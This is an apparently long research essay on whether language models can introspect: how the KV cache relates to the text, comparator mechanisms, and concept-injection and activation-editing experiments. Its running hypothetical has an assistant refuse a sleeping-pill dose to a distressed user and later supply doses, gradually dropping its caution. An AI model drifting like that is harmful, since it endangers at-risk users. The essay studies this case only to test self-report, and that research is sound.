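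The paper's algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the states. It needs the model's weights and one layer's states at every position. It tries tokens at the first position until the computed state matches the given one, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2-small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when tokens were tried in random order. Recovery from the last position's state alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work.

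The theorem assumes exact real numbers, so its guarantee can fail for long conversations when numbers are stored at finite precision. At 16 bits per number, the 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's residual vector can take at most $2^{81{,}920}$ combinations of values. At about 17.2 bits per token, the possible texts outnumber those combinations once they are longer than roughly 4,760 tokens, so some long texts must share a last-token state. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and real conversations may never share a state. The full cache avoids the problem because it grows with every token.

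Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something in a state, it is not because the information is missing. This is true only in a very weak sense of "information". In that sense, the last state at turn 20 contains the number of commas in the conversation and the caution score from turn 2, because one could recover the text and compute either of them. But an attention head can't run SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers the text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a function that inverts it.

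### Information and access

Information, as used so far, concerns what a set of facts determines. Information theory expresses the replay argument as

$$H(C \mid T, \theta) = 0$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the cache $C$ for someone who knows the text $T$ and the weights $\theta$. Access concerns what a particular reader can work out with the means and time it has. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but most people need a while to find 89 and 97.

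The caution score of 3 at turn 2 is like those factors. A researcher with the weights and a probe can compute it in one run, and the model at turn 20 may be able to retrieve it with a single attention read. For a user who has the transcript but not the weights, the cache does hold something that the text does not, because many different models could have produced the same words.

| Reader at turn 20 | Keys and values for turn 2 | Caution score from turn 2 |
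| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant, with its cache kept | The originals | Readable, if some head has learned to read it |
| A fresh copy given the same tokens | Identical to the originals | As readable as for the assistant |
| The same model, given the transcript as a quoted document | From the same weights, in a different context | Perhaps a similar score, perhaps not |
| A different model | Its own, from its own weights | An estimate from the words |
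| A person with the transcript | None | An estimate from the words |

If the assistant answers that it has become less cautious, a fresh copy given the same conversation gives that answer with the same probability, although it wrote none of the earlier replies. Any advantage over an outside reader therefore comes from having the right weights, not from having taken part in the conversation. The assistant's answer can still have value as self-knowledge, and the copy's can be just as well grounded, because both can read the same score from the same cache entries.

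The third row matters to this comparison because a transcript pasted into a user's message has different tokens before it and different markers between the turns, so the model computes different keys and values for the same words. If the model's answer differs from the assistant's, the change of context may be the reason.

A different model that reads the refusal computes its own keys and values, which reflect how that model processes the words. It may also have learned from its training data how assistants usually behave. If this other model estimates the assistant's earlier caution as well as the assistant does, the assistant's answers are no evidence that it used anything beyond the words. Researchers therefore treat a model's advantage over other models in estimating its own states as a possible sign of privileged access, meaning access to those states that an outside reader lacks.

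### How the cache and the text come apart

The replay argument assumes that the text is complete, that the weights and the arithmetic stay the same, and that nobody interferes with the activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues broke the last assumption by adding a concept vector while their model processed the first turn. Rebuilding the cache from the transcript would have removed every trace of the vector.

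Suppose an operator updates the model's weights after turn 10 but keeps the cache. The new model's heads then read keys and values that the old model computed. These are a trace of the earlier state, but the new heads may be unable to use them because they learned to read the new model's keys and values. If the operator rebuilds the cache instead, the new model can read all of it, but the entries for turn 2 now reflect how the new model processes the old model's words.

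If reasoning text is deleted and the cache is rebuilt, the cache entries change even for the words that remain. Many assistants write hidden reasoning before they reply. Suppose that at turn 2 a model wrote in its reasoning that the user sounded distressed and that an overdose was a risk, then refused the request. The model computed the refusal's keys and values while attending to that reasoning. If the software removes the reasoning and rebuilds the cache, the refusal has the same wording but different keys and values in every layer after the first. A comparator at turn 20 would then compare the present state with a rebuilt state that differs from the model's actual state at turn 2.

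A summary replaces the original tokens, so the model computes keys and values for a description of turn 2 rather than for turn 2 itself. The word "declined" in a summary may produce a caution feature, but not necessarily at its original strength. After truncation, the cache entries of later tokens can still carry information from the dropped text that the remaining text lacks, as with DeLise and Cromelin's secret codes.

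Rounding can make the numbers in a cache differ even when the text and the weights are the same. In FP16, a 16-bit number format, whole numbers above 2,048 come in steps of two. Adding 1 to 2,048 rounds back to 2,048, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that models add numbers in a different order with a cache than without one, and that in FP16 all runs diverged as a result, even when the software always took the highest-scoring token. With 32-bit numbers, the divergence shrank by at least eight orders of magnitude.

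Rounding errors can change a reply if two tokens have nearly equal scores. Once a different token is chosen, the difference is also in the text. The errors depend on the order of addition, and there is no reason to expect them to correlate with how cautious the assistant is.

### What providers keep between turns

OpenAI's *conversation state* guide describes each request to generate text as "independent and stateless". Developers either resend the earlier messages or refer to a stored response, and in both cases OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that prompt caching changes what developers pay for tokens, but the tokens still count towards the context window. By the replay argument, it makes little difference whether the provider kept the cache or rebuilt it, as long as the model receives the whole text.

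In 2026, whether an assistant can read its reasoning from earlier turns still depends on the model, and often it can't. Anthropic keeps this reasoning by default for Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6 and newer models such as Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5. For older models, including every Haiku up to 4.5, its API removes the reasoning from past turns. OpenAI made a similar change with its GPT-5.6 models, which by default see the available reasoning from earlier turns, while its older models see only the reasoning from the current turn. Under the older defaults, an assistant reads its earlier replies without the reasoning that led to them.

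In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding assistant, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cache had expired by then, so the software would have to process the text again anyway. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug caused Claude Code to clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude continued its work "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Losing the cache alone would only have required more time and computation, but losing the reasoning text changed what Claude could use.

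Long conversations lose more. Anthropic offers a compaction service that summarises the earlier parts, and its chat interfaces can also drop the oldest content first. OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens, and developers can then drop what came before it. OpenAI's guide also calls this item a summary, which suggests that it holds text rather than stored activations, though nobody outside the company can read it. A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes earlier documentation in which the user's messages stayed word for word while the encrypted item replaced the assistant's replies, tool results and reasoning. In the sleeping-pill conversation, that would preserve the request for a dose but remove the assistant's refusal, which is what the question at turn 20 is about.

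Providers also restrict the reuse of old reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted records that developers must send back for Gemini to keep its full context. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can reuse one another's reasoning, but switching to another model family removes it. Even when Luna reuses Sol's reasoning, it computes its own keys and values for the same text.

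With some of its newest models, Anthropic checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block of reasoning are the same as when the model wrote it. If they differ, the request fails, or the developer can have the block removed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check is meant to prevent others from extracting the reasoning to train rival models. As a side effect, the reasoning that remains is more likely to have the same text before it, so rebuilding the cache is more likely to produce the same keys and values.

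Hidden reasoning also gives the assistant an advantage that doesn't depend on reading its activations. If its notes from turn 2 mention the risk of an overdose, it can reread them at turn 20, while the user sees only the refusal. For a fair comparison, an outside reader must have the notes too.

### Why ordinary runs cannot show how the model answers

Two assistants could both answer the question at turn 20 correctly but by different methods. Assistant A has the toy comparator. It copies the old caution score of 3 from turn 2, subtracts the present score of 1 and reports a drop. Assistant B never uses the old score. Its attention heads retrieve the words of the refusal, its later layers compute a new estimate of how cautious such a reply is, and it compares that estimate with the present score. The model itself is recomputing the earlier score, and would do so whether or not the software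 had kept the cache.

In an ordinary run, A's cached score is a function of the text, so A's and B's answers both depend only on the text and the weights. If a researcher replaces the refusal at turn 2 with a reply that names a dose, A copies a score of 1, B judges the new reply to be a 1, and both report no change. Adding more transcripts doesn't help tell A from B, because each one changes the words and the cache together.

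Deleting the cache between turns doesn't help either, because the software rebuilds it from the text and A gets the same score of 3. A slower response shows that the server had to process the text again, but not which cache entries the heads then used. Small differences between the replies before and after a rebuild can come from rounding.

Suppose the assistant's answers track its measured caution more closely than its wording seems to allow. For instance, some firm-sounding refusals score only 1.5, and the assistant correctly reports a small drop after them. This would be good evidence against a version of B that judges by tone. But B has the same weights that produced the 1.5, so it could apply them to the words again and get the same number. The number of layers limits this somewhat. If caution takes 60 of 64 layers to form, only four remain to compare the scores and word an answer, unless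 B first writes out its judgement. To use that limit as evidence, a researcher has to look inside the model to find where the score forms.

A researcher can tell the two assistants apart by changing the cached score but not the entries that identify the words. Experiments that edit activations aim to do this. If the researcher lowers the score at turn 2 from 3 to 1, A reports no change, while B still reports a drop.

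## How comparing states differs from inferring a change from the transcript

Lowering the cached score tells assistants A and B apart because A's answer depends on that score and B's doesn't. A contains a comparator, a mechanism that holds a trace of an earlier state beside the present one and gives an output that depends on the difference. For a report of change to come from a comparator, four conditions have to hold:

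1. The model retains a trace of the earlier state. In the sleeping-pill conversation, this is the caution score of 3 in the cached keys and values of turn 2.
2. The present state is available where the model reads the trace, and in the same format.
3. Some activation depends on the difference between the two.
4. That activation causes the model's report.

Call the past score $b$, the present score $a$ and the output $f(a,b)$. The output depends on the difference if it responds when one score changes alone, but stays the same when both shift by the same amount $c$:

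$$f(a + c,\; b + c) = f(a, b)$$

The neuron in the toy circuit has this property, since adding $c$ to both scores leaves $b - a - 1$ unchanged. A head that only copies the past score doesn't have it, because its output changes from $b$ to $b + c$. A trained network would probably have the property only roughly and over a limited range of scores.

### The comparator in motor control

The term "comparator" comes from research on movement. In 1950 the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described how an animal can distinguish sensations caused by its own movements from those caused by something outside it. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of that command, called the efference copy, to predict what the senses should register. A comparator then checks the prediction against what they do register. *The Brain in (Willed) Action* defines comparators more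 broadly, as mechanisms that compare signals and use the result to regulate a system. A transformer at turn 20 would compare its current state with a record of the past, whereas the comparator in motor control uses a prediction about the present.

Psychologists have also used the comparator model to explain the sense of agency, the impression that one has caused an event. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*. In each of two experiments, 16 people tried to hit a target on a screen with quick pen strokes, without seeing their hand or the cursor. The program sometimes showed a hit as a miss or a near miss as a hit, and participants rated how responsible they felt for the result. Under the comparator model, people should feel responsible whenever the feedback matches their movement, including when a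 miss is shown as a miss. But the ratings depended on whether the screen showed a hit, regardless of how they had moved. In the first experiment, the data were $3.56 \times 10^{116}$ times more probable under a model in which people compare the feedback with their goal.

The brain may still compare predictions with feedback to steer the arm, but the experiment counts against the idea that people's reports of agency come from that comparison. *The Forward Model* makes the milder claim that a prediction error must combine with context and beliefs before it becomes a judgement of agency. A language model could likewise contain a working comparator but answer questions about itself without using it, which is why the fourth condition is needed.

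### Other routes to the same answer

The assistant at turn 20 can correctly say that it has become less cautious without comparing states. In transcript inference, it reads the refusal at turn 2 and the doses at turn 19 and concludes that something must have changed, as an outside reader would.

Recomputation is assistant B's method. It does involve a comparison, but the earlier result plays no part in it.

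A model can detect an anomaly without comparing its current state to an earlier one. It registers that some activation is unusual for its context and answers yes when someone asks about a change, but it needn't identify what is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect injected concepts this way, noticing that something is off without reliably identifying the concept. A caution comparator is more specific because it identifies which quantity changed and in which direction.

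The model can also read an earlier state without comparing it to anything. For example, an attention head copies the 3 from turn 2, and the model answers that it used to be very careful. The question "have you become less cautious?" already suggests a decrease, so a reader can easily mistake a correct statement about turn 2 for a comparison.

### From words to earlier conclusions

A transformer has no transcript to consult apart from its cache, so rereading text and reading earlier activations are the same operation in the network. We therefore can't distinguish comparing states from inferring a change from the transcript by whether the model reads activations or text.

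Inferring a change from the transcript requires extracting only the words, while a comparator must extract a conclusion that the model reached at the time, in this case how cautious the reply was. A cache entry can indicate which word stood at a position, what the sentence was about, how firm its tone was, or that the model had judged the user to be at risk. Lindsey describes a similar range for models judging whether they meant to say a word: they could attend to anything from the raw input to a late-layer representation of what they were about to say.

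*MEMENTO* (2026) gives evidence that cached entries carry conclusions as well as words. Its models write a short summary after each block of reasoning, and later tokens can attend to the summary but not to the block. The model computes the summary's keys and values while the block is still visible. When the researchers discarded these entries and recomputed them from the prompt and the summaries alone, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, even though the text of the summaries was the same. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models had learned to use the original kind of entry. The lost information was about the problem the model was solving, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can read entries as a record of its own caution.

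### Definitions of introspection

Whether a comparator counts as introspection depends on the definition of introspection. One example is a bare comparator, which is the toy circuit plus a connection from its output to a sentence about having changed.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini models for a poem about elephants and an account of how it was written. One model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, and they rejected the account as an imitation of human writers. In another case, a model correctly inferred from the style of its replies that its sampling temperature was low. They accepted this as a minimal form of introspection because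 the temperature had affected the text from which the model inferred its answer.

Both a bare comparator and transcript inference meet this definition. With transcript inference, if a looser state at turn 19 led to looser wording, and the model then reads that wording and reports a change, a causal process connects the state to the report.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to an account of introspection that would include someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken during sleep and concludes that they have a fever. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also repeated the sampling temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always judged their temperature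 to be high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models that read the same sentence, and neither group did better than guessing.

Temperature affects only which tokens are chosen, so a model could at best check how often the chosen tokens were ones it had given a low probability. A single short sentence provides few tokens to check.

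How well a comparator meets Song and colleagues' definition depends on which computation is counted. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a conversation of 10,000 tokens, an outsider with the weights and a probe needs roughly $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations to measure the caution score at every turn. The assistant, with its cache in place, can read the score while processing one more token, which takes about a ten-thousandth as many operations. But it already performed the larger number of operations when it filled the cache, and the definition doesn't specify whether past computation counts. If it does, the assistant has no obvious advantage over the outsider with the probe. And when the wording makes the drop in caution clear, an outsider with only the transcript does just as well.

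Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state: the description must be accurate, it must causally depend on that state, the influence must not run through the model's sampled outputs, and the model must have represented the fact about itself internally before putting it into words. A working comparator meets the accuracy criterion, at least outside the toy circuit's failure cases. It also meets the causal criterion, because a different score at turn 2 would have led to a different report.

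The rule about sampled outputs is harder to apply. The words of turn 2 helped to produce the score, but the score can affect the answer without passing through any words. But Lindsey adds that a response doesn't demonstrate introspective awareness if the description could be inferred from earlier outputs. It could be in the sleeping-pill conversation, so even a perfect comparator wouldn't demonstrate introspective awareness there. A demonstration needs two replies that read alike but have different scores.

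Lindsey's last criterion is meant to exclude cases like a model that is steered towards "love" and then completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The state turns directly into a word, without the model recognising anything. A comparator comes closer to meeting this criterion, because low caution doesn't by itself produce "yes", and the neuron for "less cautious than before" activates before the answer begins. It remains open whether this neuron represents a fact about the model or only a fact about the text.

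*Can LLMs Introspect?* holds that introspection requires a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the model's own representations. It treats privileged access as necessary but not sufficient. Its counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as a state of the model. Similarly, a bimetallic strip bends with temperature, but calling it a representation of temperature adds little unless something uses it as a stand-in for temperature. The same applies to a bare comparator, which only connects a difference to a sentence.

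The paper lists three properties that would be stronger evidence. For the comparator, the first is that its output should respond to drops in caution across topics and wordings. Second, other parts of the model should use that output as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer or return to the earlier standard. Third, it should be possible to separate what the output is proposed to represent from whatever triggers it. To check this, a user could paste in a conversation in which another assistant becomes careless. If the direction for "less cautious than before" responds as strongly as it does when the model itself becomes less cautious, it represents a change in the text rather than in the model.

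| Requirement | Bare comparator | Transcript inference | Recomputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate and causally linked (Comșa and Shanahan) | Yes | Yes, through the text | Yes, the past through the text |
| More reliable than an equally cheap outside process (Song and colleagues) | Possible where the words leave the score unclear | No | Possible, thanks to the model's own weights |
| No influence through sampled outputs (Lindsey) | Yes | No | Not for the past state |
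| Internal representation of the fact before the report (Lindsey) | Arguable | Possible, but inferred from the text | Arguable |
| Content about one's own representations (*Can LLMs Introspect?*) | Not by itself | No | Not by itself |

MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* combines several of these ideas by calling for "privileged, causal self-consistency" between a model's self-explanations and its mechanisms or behaviour. A comparator could meet this standard in favourable cases, but recomputation could too, at least for facts about behaviour.

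### The limits of tests that use only text

The best-known early attempt to show privileged access used only text. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model to predict the same properties of the first model's answers. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model.

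Binder and colleagues suggested self-simulation as a likely mechanism, in which the model internally works out what it would answer, then reads the property off that answer. This is recomputation, which can give a model a real advantage over outsiders but doesn't involve any earlier state. Lindsey prefers to call it self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has since reported that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in certain ways) without specific training for it. For the question at turn 20, such results make it more plausible that the assistant can outdo an outside reader, but they don't show whether it would do so by comparing or by recomputing.

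Another approach is to make the visible text uninformative. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strict privileged access to a quantity as the case where an observer with only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. The researchers told four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, without telling them what the score measured. It came from a probe on the model's activations, which could still vary from turn to turn because the text before the sentence kept growing. Some models gained some control over the score in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. The experiment tested control, so a model could fail it and still be able to report a change. But it shows how to get many copies of the same sentence produced with different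 internal states, which is the kind of material needed to apply Lindsey's criterion.

A model's reports about its state can also be accurate on ordinary text without depending on that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned models to report low-level facts about themselves, such as the activation of one neuron at one token. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one during the run. For neurons in late layers and at tokens well before the question, the reports did not follow the new value at all. The models had learned to predict the neuron's value from other features that usually accompany it. The reports tracked the new values well only for early-layer neurons at tokens close to the question, with correlations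 as high as 0.86.

Training on replaced values as well as natural ones fixed most of this. Tang and colleagues therefore require a model to report both kinds accurately. A model that is accurate only on natural values is producing its reports without using the state, while one that succeeds only on replaced values is detecting anomalies. The same requirement would apply to an assistant's reports about its caution.

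A model can also infer a change from the text of its own answer. *Introspection in LLMs* points out that once a model's output feeds back into it, direct knowledge of a state is hard to distinguish from inference. The essay treats this as a weakness of current measurement, not as a reason to limit introspection to a single pass through the network. A researcher can reduce the problem by recording the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the first word of the answer, before the model has written anything it could reread.

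Text-only tests are still useful for ruling things out. If the assistant's reports don't track its measured caution, there is no match between the two that a comparator would be needed to explain.

### What each route predicts

The edit that separated A from B lowers the cached score at turn 2 from 3 to 1. The table shows the results of this edit and three other tests for all five routes when the assistant really has become less cautious.

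| Route | Score at turn 2 edited | All attention to turn 2 cut | Another model reads the transcript | Only the text is kept and the cache rebuilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparator | Reports no change | Reports no change | The other model does worse where the words leave the score unclear | Reports the drop |
| Transcript inference | Still reports the drop | Loses its evidence | The other model does about as well | Reports the drop |
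| Recomputation | Still reports the drop | Loses its evidence | The other model does worse where the words leave the score unclear | Reports the drop |
| Anomaly detection | Reports that something is unusual | Depends on where the detector sits | Nothing to detect without an edit | Nothing to detect |
| Earlier state read alone | Says it was not very cautious at turn 2 | Loses its evidence | The other model does worse where the words leave the score unclear | Says it was cautious at turn 2 |

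In the last column the routes mostly agree, because rebuilding the cache removes the edit.

Cutting attention removes access to both the words and the score, because the same cache entries carry them. In the earlier example, blocking attention to "pharmacist" raises the head's weights on "weather" and "cautious" to 0.27 and 0.73, so it copies $0.27 \times 2 + 0.73 \times 1 \approx 1.3$. This differs from the present score by only 0.3, so the neuron stays at zero. The comparator's output then indicates "no change" when the correct result would be "unknown". It works better to block attention to turn 2 only from layer 41 upward, so that the comparator loses the score while lower layers can still read the words.

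A report that survives the cut might still depend on the earlier state. *Positions Are Not Facts* cites several preprints in which later states kept information after researchers had edited or hidden its source. The states at turn 3 may have included a copy of the caution score from turn 2 before the edit, and a head at turn 20 could read that copy. To rule this out, the researcher has to recompute the positions after turn 2 with the edit in place, or find the copies and edit those too.

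Interventions such as edits can make a model report a state correctly through a path that bypasses the state, as Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They thought that Lindsey's injection experiment avoided this problem because a vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of being injected. A commenter disagreed and imagined a playwright who has bet that the word "aardvark" will fit into a play. In a scene about brain stimulation, the playwright has a patient say "yes" to feeling something so that the next line can mention an aardvark. An injected concept might similarly make the model say "yes" because that answer leads to a mention of the concept.

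Lindsey responded with a prompt that let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still reported injections in 18 percent of 50 trials, about the same rate as before, and Morris and Plunkett, as well as the commenter, took this as decent evidence against the objection. The same objection applies to the sleeping-pill case. An edit that strengthens caution at turn 2 could make carefulness a more prominent topic at turn 20, and the model could naturally mention it by saying "I used to be more careful."

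### Editing the past, the present, both or neither

A two-by-two design separates the routes better than any single edit. In this example with invented scores, the assistant's caution stays at 3 throughout the conversation without any edit, and the text is the same in every run. The edit lowers the caution score by 2 in the activations of turn 2, in those from which the model answers at turn 20, in both, or in neither. At turn 20, the model is asked whether the assistant has become more cautious, less cautious, or neither since turn 2.

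| Route | Neither edited (3, then 3) | Past edited (1, then 3) | Present edited (3, then 1) | Both edited (1, then 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparator | No change | More cautious | Less cautious | No change |
| Transcript inference | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Recomputation | No change | No change | Less cautious | Less cautious |
| Anomaly detection | No change | Something is unusual | Something is unusual | Something is unusual |
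| Earlier state read alone | No change | More cautious | No change | More cautious |

A comparator should report a change only when exactly one of the two states has been edited. An anomaly detector should also react when both have been edited, because a score of 1 is equally unusual for this text at either turn. The row for an earlier state read alone is based on the assumption that the model treats its present caution as normal.

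Existing experiments cover parts of this table. In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection was active while the model answered, which corresponds to editing the present. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues edited only the past and removed the vector before asking. Neither experiment alone shows what happens when the model's past and present carry the same edit.

Asking for the direction of a change also guards against a simpler confound, a general bias towards answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, asking whether the model detected an injected thought as well as unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The injections made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, so a "yes" about injected thoughts meant little. Larger models may not have this bias, according to the paper.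 In the two-by-two design, the bias should be strongest when both states are edited, which is where a comparator should report nothing. The bias also wouldn't explain why a model answers "more cautious" in one case and "less cautious" in another.

Editing the past state will also change the present one, since later positions read the altered entries. Suppose this lowers the present score by 0.5. When the researcher edits both states, the past score is then 1 and the present score is 0.5, instead of both being 1. The toy neuron, with its threshold of 1, would not fire, but a more sensitive comparator would correctly detect the small drop, and the researcher could mistake it for an anomaly detector. The researcher should therefore measure both scores after the edits and adjust the present one until they match.

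A more sophisticated anomaly detector could be mistaken for a comparator. As Lindsey notes, what counts as a normal activation depends on the prompt, so a detector needs a baseline that varies with the context. If that baseline is an average of the model's own earlier activations, the detector is in effect a comparator, though it has no particular access to turn 2. To test for that access, an experimenter can make the same edit to turn 2 and the present turn, leaving turns 3 to 19 unchanged. The average barely changes, so this detector still reports a change, whereas a comparator that reads turn 2 reports none.

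If the model does not report a change when both states are edited, the edits could also have impaired its ability to answer. To check this, the researcher can lower the past score by 2 and the present score by 4. The difference is again 2, so a comparator should report that the assistant has become less cautious.

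## Experiments that alter earlier activations and leave the text unchanged

The best-known experiment with altered activations is Lindsey's injected-thought test. Lindsey tells a Claude model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. After a fixed reply of "Ok", the first trial begins, and the model has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

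Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words by recording a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then injected a vector from the line break before the question through the end of the reply, so the model could answer from its present activations without consulting any earlier ones. At the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words.

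On 100 trials without an injection, the models never reported one. Their true false alarm rate is probably below 3 percent, because a model with a 3 percent rate would get through 100 trials without a false alarm only about 5 percent of the time. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model noticed random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, rather than the usual 2, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

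The explanation in the prompt matters a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent of 50 trials. But only two of those 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to changing an earlier state. Lindsey added the vector to the activations at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, though dropping the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse. However, a model asked what it is thinking about can name whichever concept is active, so a lingering tendency to talk about bread would be enough to produce the answer "bread".

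### Editing only the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the vector only during the first turn of the conversation and removed it before asking their question. The first turn consisted of a user message describing the experiment and a fixed assistant reply, a pair of braces. The second turn contained the question and the prefilled words "The answer is", after which the researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token. Since the text is the same with and without the injection, any shift towards "yes" must come from the altered cache.

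Reading the probabilities directly makes very small effects visible. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Pearson-Vogel's early write-up of the method under the online name vgel, reports that injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15 to 0.52 percent. Someone who only sampled replies would have seen "no" almost every time and concluded that the injection had no effect.

vgel then added a document to the first message, which summarised Janus's argument about information flow and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, "yes" rose from 0.8 to 53 percent for "cat" and to 20 percent for "bread". The document could have helped simply by being long, since it gave the vector many more tokens to alter. But with filler text of the same length, the cat injection raised "yes" to only 4 percent.

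### Twenty-four prompts

The full study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts, with ten vectors for each. It combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background document.

In the first description, which was correct, the researcher injects concepts into the model's activations. In a second, incorrect one, the researcher had fine-tuned the weights. A vague one included only the claim that the researcher could make a concept "more salient", and a poetic one was about echoes and resonance. The background was either empty or one of five texts: the document about introspection, filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, or a short history of introspection in human psychology.

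With the correct description and no document, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. With the introspection document, it was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. The document made the model far more sensitive to injections and added only 0.6 percentage points of false alarms.

To compare prompts, the researchers averaged the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one. A model whose answers don't depend on the injection scores 50 percent. The correct description scored 50.1 percent without a document and 69.6 percent with the introspection document. The vague description with filler text had the best score, 84 percent. The incorrect description also scored 84 percent with the introspection document, so the model reported fine-tuning that had not happened at least as readily as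 an injection that had. It seems to have detected a change without identifying what the researchers had done.

Some prompts made the answers useless. When the prompt combined the correct description with the poetic text, the model said "yes" with a probability of 47 percent even without an injection, and the injection lowered that probability.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest two reasons why the vague description succeeded, but tested neither. Explicit talk of manipulating a model's internals may trigger a learned habit of denying internal states, or the model may simply find it easier to process a question about what seems prominent. They also concede that the vague question asks whether a concept seems salient "right now", so the model can answer from the concept's lasting effect. The results for the correct description are therefore more informative here, although the numbers are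 lower.

### Recovering the concept

A shift towards "yes" doesn't show that the model has any information about which concept was injected. To test for this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector as before, showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials and read the probabilities of the digits, both at the output and at intermediate layers. Because of the shuffling, a higher probability of saying "love" doesn't by itself help the model answer correctly, since the number for "love" might be 3 in one trial and 7 in the next.

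They measured the result as mutual information, which is how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. For nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing the nine concepts down to about three. The correct description gave 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the introspection document. All three measurements come from late intermediate layers, where the information was strongest, rather than from the model's final answer.

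Accuracy varied widely by concept. Under the best prompt, the readout at layer 62 was correct 99.9 percent of the time for "programming", 89 percent for "death" and 86 percent for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". A high score can also reflect a bias toward one answer. With the correct description and the introspection document, the readout gave "programming" in 99.7 percent of the trials where that concept was injected, but also in 43 percent of trials on average across all nine concepts. "Love" scored only 39 percent, but this is better evidence than it looks, because the readout gave "love" in just 5 percent of trials on average. Mutual information takes such biases into account.

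In this model, prompts that increased sensitivity to injections also tended to give more information about the concept, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 24 prompts. But sensitivity does not account for false alarms, and with the prompt that gave 1.66 bits, the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. So the cache can hold usable information about a concept even when the model's answers do not show whether an injection took place.

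### Noise and a general lean towards "yes"

Any large disturbance might make a model more likely to answer "yes", and Llama-3.1-8B has such a bias. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore asked control questions after the same injections. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and by up to 8 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

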